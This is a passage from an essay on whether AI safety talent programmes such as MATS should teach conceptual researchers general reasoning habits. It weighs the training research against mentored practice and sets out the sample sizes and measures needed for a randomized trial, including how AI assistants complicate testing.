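Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 such programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published results for a comparison group or fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. She pointed out that 30 per cent of alumni in MATS's 2024 survey would have come without a stipend, and that such people would probably have entered alignment research anyway. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that it mainly tries to get strong people into the field faster. After the audit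 appeared, the training organisation ML4Good published its own impact assessment and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

### The argument for teaching general habits

We therefore can't tell from the programmes' records whether conceptual researchers should spend time on general reasoning habits. One can still argue from the research on training that they should. The argument is that researchers make mistakes because of general reasoning errors, that training reduces those errors, that the improvement carries over to conceptual work, and that the training is worth the time.

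Confirmation bias could easily mislead someone who works mainly with definitions. Suppose a researcher defines an optimizer as anything that reaches the same small set of outcomes from many starting points. A thermostat fits, because it brings a room to 20 degrees from almost any temperature, and so does a chess program that wins from many positions. But the researcher chose these cases because they fit, like people in the number task who only try even numbers, so they are weak evidence for the definition. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also fits, and few people would call it an optimizer. A debiasing course would have to teach the habit of looking for counterexamples like this one.

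Nobody seems to have studied how often such errors hold conceptual researchers back. Refine's organiser thought that independent conceptual researchers must want to start at once, cope with the hardships of working alone, generate their own ideas, and be able to make mistakes and update. Most of his five participants did well on these, but each needed to improve on at least one. Of these, debiasing courses teach only updating. He also thought that the participants would have got further if they had started with a detailed model of the alignment problem, which is subject knowledge. Soares's infinity example suggests that researchers can also fail because they lack the right concept.

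Someone could investigate this without running a course, by collecting conceptual proposals that their authors later abandoned. Two readers could independently classify what went wrong in each case, such as an overlooked counterexample, a missing piece of mathematics or a badly chosen question. If overlooked counterexamples were rare, there would be little point in training people to look for them.

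The evidence that training reduces errors is better, but it comes mostly from ordinary students. Swaryandini and colleagues found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations on such students. Alignment programmes are much more selective. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort. People who already avoid an error gain nothing from a lesson about it. If a lesson stops one in three of the people who make an error from making it, it helps 20 people in 100 when 60 make the error, but only 5 when 15 do. CFAR's 2015 participants showed no significant bias in calibration, anchoring or framing even before their workshop.

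Ability doesn't protect people from every error, however, since professional philosophers are swayed by the order in which they see cases about as much as other academics are. Programmes may also select for something other than good judgment. In summer 2026 many MATS applicants took a test of research taste that asked them to assess a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.03) between their scores and the main application score, which combines research skills, technical ability and soft skills. These applicants had all passed an earlier round of selection, which weakens any correlation, but the result suggests that strong applicants vary considerably in judgment and so may have something to learn.

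No study has tested whether the improvement carries over to conceptual work, and there is very little indirect evidence that it does. The nearest evidence is from the racing case and the disguised telephone polls, where some people used a rule without being reminded. But people in the polls were answering a direct question, and those given the racing case had to decide by the end of the class. A conceptual researcher may work for months without being asked a direct question or having to make a decision by a deadline.

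The 2026 reanalysis of the forecasting tournament found that training changed people's explanations but not their accuracy. The tournament could measure accuracy because every question resolved. Conceptual researchers judge each other mostly by written arguments, so if training made their arguments look better without making them right more often, the field would probably count the training as a success.

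Whether the training is worth the time depends on how long it takes. A researcher who works 1,800 hours a year makes up for a one-hour lesson if it makes that year's work just 0.06 per cent more productive. If the lesson led them to abandon a single dead end, it would save many times the hour it took. A four-day retreat like the one in the 2016 summer programme takes 8 per cent of the working days in a ten-week fellowship, so the remaining days would have to be about 9 per cent more productive to make up for it before the fellowship ends. In the studies of training, longer courses did not reliably have larger effects. A short lesson is therefore reasonable to try even if it probably does nothing. A long retreat needs evidence that nobody has yet collected, unless its organisers want it for other reasons such as recruitment.

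### Practice with a mentor

The main alternative is to have people work on the field's own problems while an experienced researcher criticises their work. Kidd writes that producing a researcher "often requires apprenticeship" with scarce mentors, who pass on knowledge that is hard to put into words. This agrees with Willingham's view that people learn to think well about a subject by learning the subject.

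MATS alumni value this kind of teaching. In the 2024 survey, 72 per cent said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 82 per cent said the same of their peers. In the summer 2023 cohort, according to MATS, 61 per cent said that at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor. But all of them had a mentor, so the surveys can't show how they would have done without one. Refine's participants got feedback on their ideas but no mentor of their own. However, there were only five of them and their goal was much more ambitious, so they are a poor comparison group.

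The best controlled evidence is indirect. Critical-thinking courses had a larger average effect on tests about their own subject than on general ones, even when both tests were standardized. The Princeton students, who got detailed comments on their argument maps, wrote better philosophy essays than the comparison students and gained more on the law-school test. This result supports mentored practice. It also supports the compatible proposal of teaching a general skill, because the students practised one method of analysis on texts from their own field.

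A mentor's criticism is less reliable in conceptual work than in experimental work, because conceptual mentors have had few results to check their own judgment against. The Warsaw philosophy students came to share their teachers' verdicts on famous cases, but this may have been either progress or only conformity. Conjecture started Refine partly because the available mentorship centred on a few existing research directions.

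Mentors are also scarce. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise juniors was holding organisations back. A lesson on looking for counterexamples doesn't need a senior researcher, so it might at least let mentors spend their time on mistakes that only they can see.

### Advice, and how well the evidence supports it

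A programme should teach two or three principles, each with a clear statement and worked examples. This recommendation has the best support, because Fong's participants did best when they got both the statement and the examples, and Aczel's students gained little from lessons on ten errors at once. The pooled analysis favoured lessons on several biases, but many of those lessons were games. For conceptual research, two natural principles are to look for a counterexample to a definition and to ask how often theories of the same kind have turned out to be right.

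Moderate evidence supports varying the subjects of the practice problems and including some about alignment. Fong and Nisbett's students kept their skill for two weeks in the domain they had trained in but lost part of it in other domains, so future alignment researchers should practise on alignment problems. A session might go from the number task to the cake with honey to the definition of an optimizer, after which trainees would work out what the three have in common. Comparing examples this way helped people with the tumour puzzle and the negotiation stories.

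Learners should also get feedback and repeat the exercises several times, though the MACBETH experiments give stronger evidence for repetition than for feedback. Puzzles like Arnold's are useful because their answers are certain. But they come with the question already formulated, and researchers at an early stage often have to find the question themselves, so puzzles can be only part of the practice.

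A trigger-action plan may also help if its trigger is hard to miss. One example is "Before I share a draft, I will write down the best counterexample I can find", whose trigger requires only that the researcher have a draft. Nobody has tested this on researchers, but it takes almost no effort.

Finally, programmes should retest people some months later without warning, mainly because organisers otherwise won't find out whether anyone still uses the habit. The test may also help a little with retention, since the review by the Informed Health Choices team found that practising on test questions improves it.

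### A trial that could answer the question

By Lehr's formula, detecting an effect of 0.26 takes 16/0.26², or about 237 people in each group and 474 in all. That is nearly four MATS cohorts, and most other programmes admit far fewer people.

The true number is higher because someone has to grade the arguments. Graders disagree, and their disagreement adds noise to the scores. Reliability, written r, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the arguments. Noise makes the standard deviation larger by a factor of 1/√r, which shrinks the measured effect from d to d√r. The formula then becomes n = 16/(d²r). These are the people needed in each group:

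| True effect | Perfect grading | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100 | 125 | 200 |
| 0.26 | 237 | 296 | 473 |
| 0.13 | 947 | 1,183 | 1,893 |

The last row assumes that people lose half of the average effect before the test, as the Spanish pupils did within six months. If a single grader has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four independent graders has a reliability of 0.8. With 296 people in each group, four graders per argument would mean 2,368 gradings, or nearly 800 hours at 20 minutes each. This is expensive but not unreasonable for a field that has spent at least $70 million on talent programmes, by Thomas-Walters's estimate.

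MATS has tried two measures that take less work, and neither looks adequate. Reviewers score the research plans that fellows write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) compared these scores with mentors' ratings in three cohorts and found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The correlations with later publications were close to zero. The graders may have been inconsistent, or the quality of a plan may differ from the quality of the research. Either way, a trial that used these scores could easily miss a real improvement.

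Mentors' ratings cover four areas, from technical skill to commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variance in these ratings, which implies that pairs of ratings correlate at about 0.5 to 0.6 on average. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, where a good impression in one area raises the ratings in the others, but good researchers may also be good at all four. Either way, the ratings are unlikely to show an improvement in one habit, such as looking for counterexamples.

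A better test would hide a known flaw in a realistic task. Several months after the lesson, each participant could get a short draft to comment on, as researchers often do for colleagues. One draft might define deception as causing someone to have a false belief and support this with four examples that fit. A careful reader should object that an honest mistake also causes false beliefs. Other drafts should contain no such flaw, so that participants who merely became more critical of everything would not score better. Graders who don't know who had the lesson would record whether each participant found the flaw. Participants would have to agree at the start to be tested without knowing which tasks were tests. This measures only criticism of other people's ideas, so participants should also write an argument of their own for blind grading.

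The organisers could randomly assign half of each cohort to take the lesson in the first week and the other half to take it after the final test. Everyone would eventually get the lesson, which makes a waiting list easier to accept than a permanent control group. While the second group waits, it should spend the same hours on research with mentors, because that is what the lesson replaces. The follow-up can last only until the second group takes the lesson, so to measure effects months later, a ten-week programme would have to delay that group's lesson until months after the fellowship ended.

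Pooling cohorts is straightforward if the organisers randomly split each cohort in half, compare the halves, and average the differences across cohorts. Otherwise, a strong cohort with more trained people could make the lesson look more effective than it is. MATS (2026) is moving to three cohorts a year, which at 120 people each would supply 592 participants in under two years. But only a minority of them do conceptual research. If 15 in each cohort did, recruiting even the 474 people needed with perfect grading would take more than ten years.

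Recruiting rejected applicants would be faster. At least 600 people reached the last stage of MATS's summer 2026 selection and about 120 got offers, leaving some 480 strong candidates without a place. Many of them might want to take a short online course with randomly assigned start dates, and since they don't share an office, those trained first would be less likely to pass on what they learned to the waiting group. Two rounds of applicants might be enough even if only two-thirds took part. Most would be interested in experimental work, but they would be similar in ability and motivation to the people the programmes want to train.

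Adjusting for application data would reduce the required sample by a third at best. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) found that these data explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variance in mentors' later ratings, in cohorts of 55 to 67 people. The organisers should publish the analysis plan before the trial starts. Giving a random half of the participants a hint just before the test would distinguish forgetting the habit from failing to notice that it applies.

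With 296 people in each group and an outcome measure with a reliability of 0.8, a measured effect of zero would rule out any true benefit larger than about 0.18 standard deviations. That result would justify dropping the training, which none of the existing data do.

Thomas-Walters proposes a different study to test whether whole fellowships work. It would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed and see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. The comparison is fair if rankings near the cut-off are mostly noise, and she cites some evidence that they are. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, LawrenceC reports a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The changes between the first rating and a later one had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and the later standouts had started as "somewhat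 above average" and "below average".

A commenter from ML4Good objected that courses exist mainly for their few best participants, whom a comparison at the admission cut-off leaves out. Thomas-Walters answered that these are the people most likely to succeed without help. Others suggested randomizing admission. Kidd objects that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that admitting somewhat weaker people could do harm when very powerful AI may be only a few years away. A trial that randomizes only the date of a short lesson would avoid this problem, because every mentor would keep the fellows they chose, but it wouldn't test whether the fellowship as a whole is worth its cost.

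### AI assistants

AI assistants make any such test harder to run. Of the 393 people who took the MATS research-taste test, reviewers flagged 24 for misusing AI tools. Those 24 averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the 64.4 average for applicants in the top category. An unsupervised test can therefore measure the assistant instead of the person, and the assistant may add far more than the 0.26 that a lesson might. A trial would have to supervise the participants or give everyone the same assistant.

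People in the MATS interviews thought automation was raising the bar for what junior researchers must contribute. If an assistant can list ten possible counterexamples to a definition within a minute, being able to think of them matters less, while remembering to ask for them and being able to tell which are real matter more. Judging them requires knowledge of the subject, which favours practice with a mentor.

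Researchers may no longer need much training to remember to ask, because they can set up an assistant to criticize every draft before anyone else sees it. The habit would then hardly need to transfer from the classroom, at least for errors that show up in a draft. Nobody seems to have compared this setup with teaching the habit. The trial could do so by adding a third group that gets the assistant but no lesson, which would require another 296 people.
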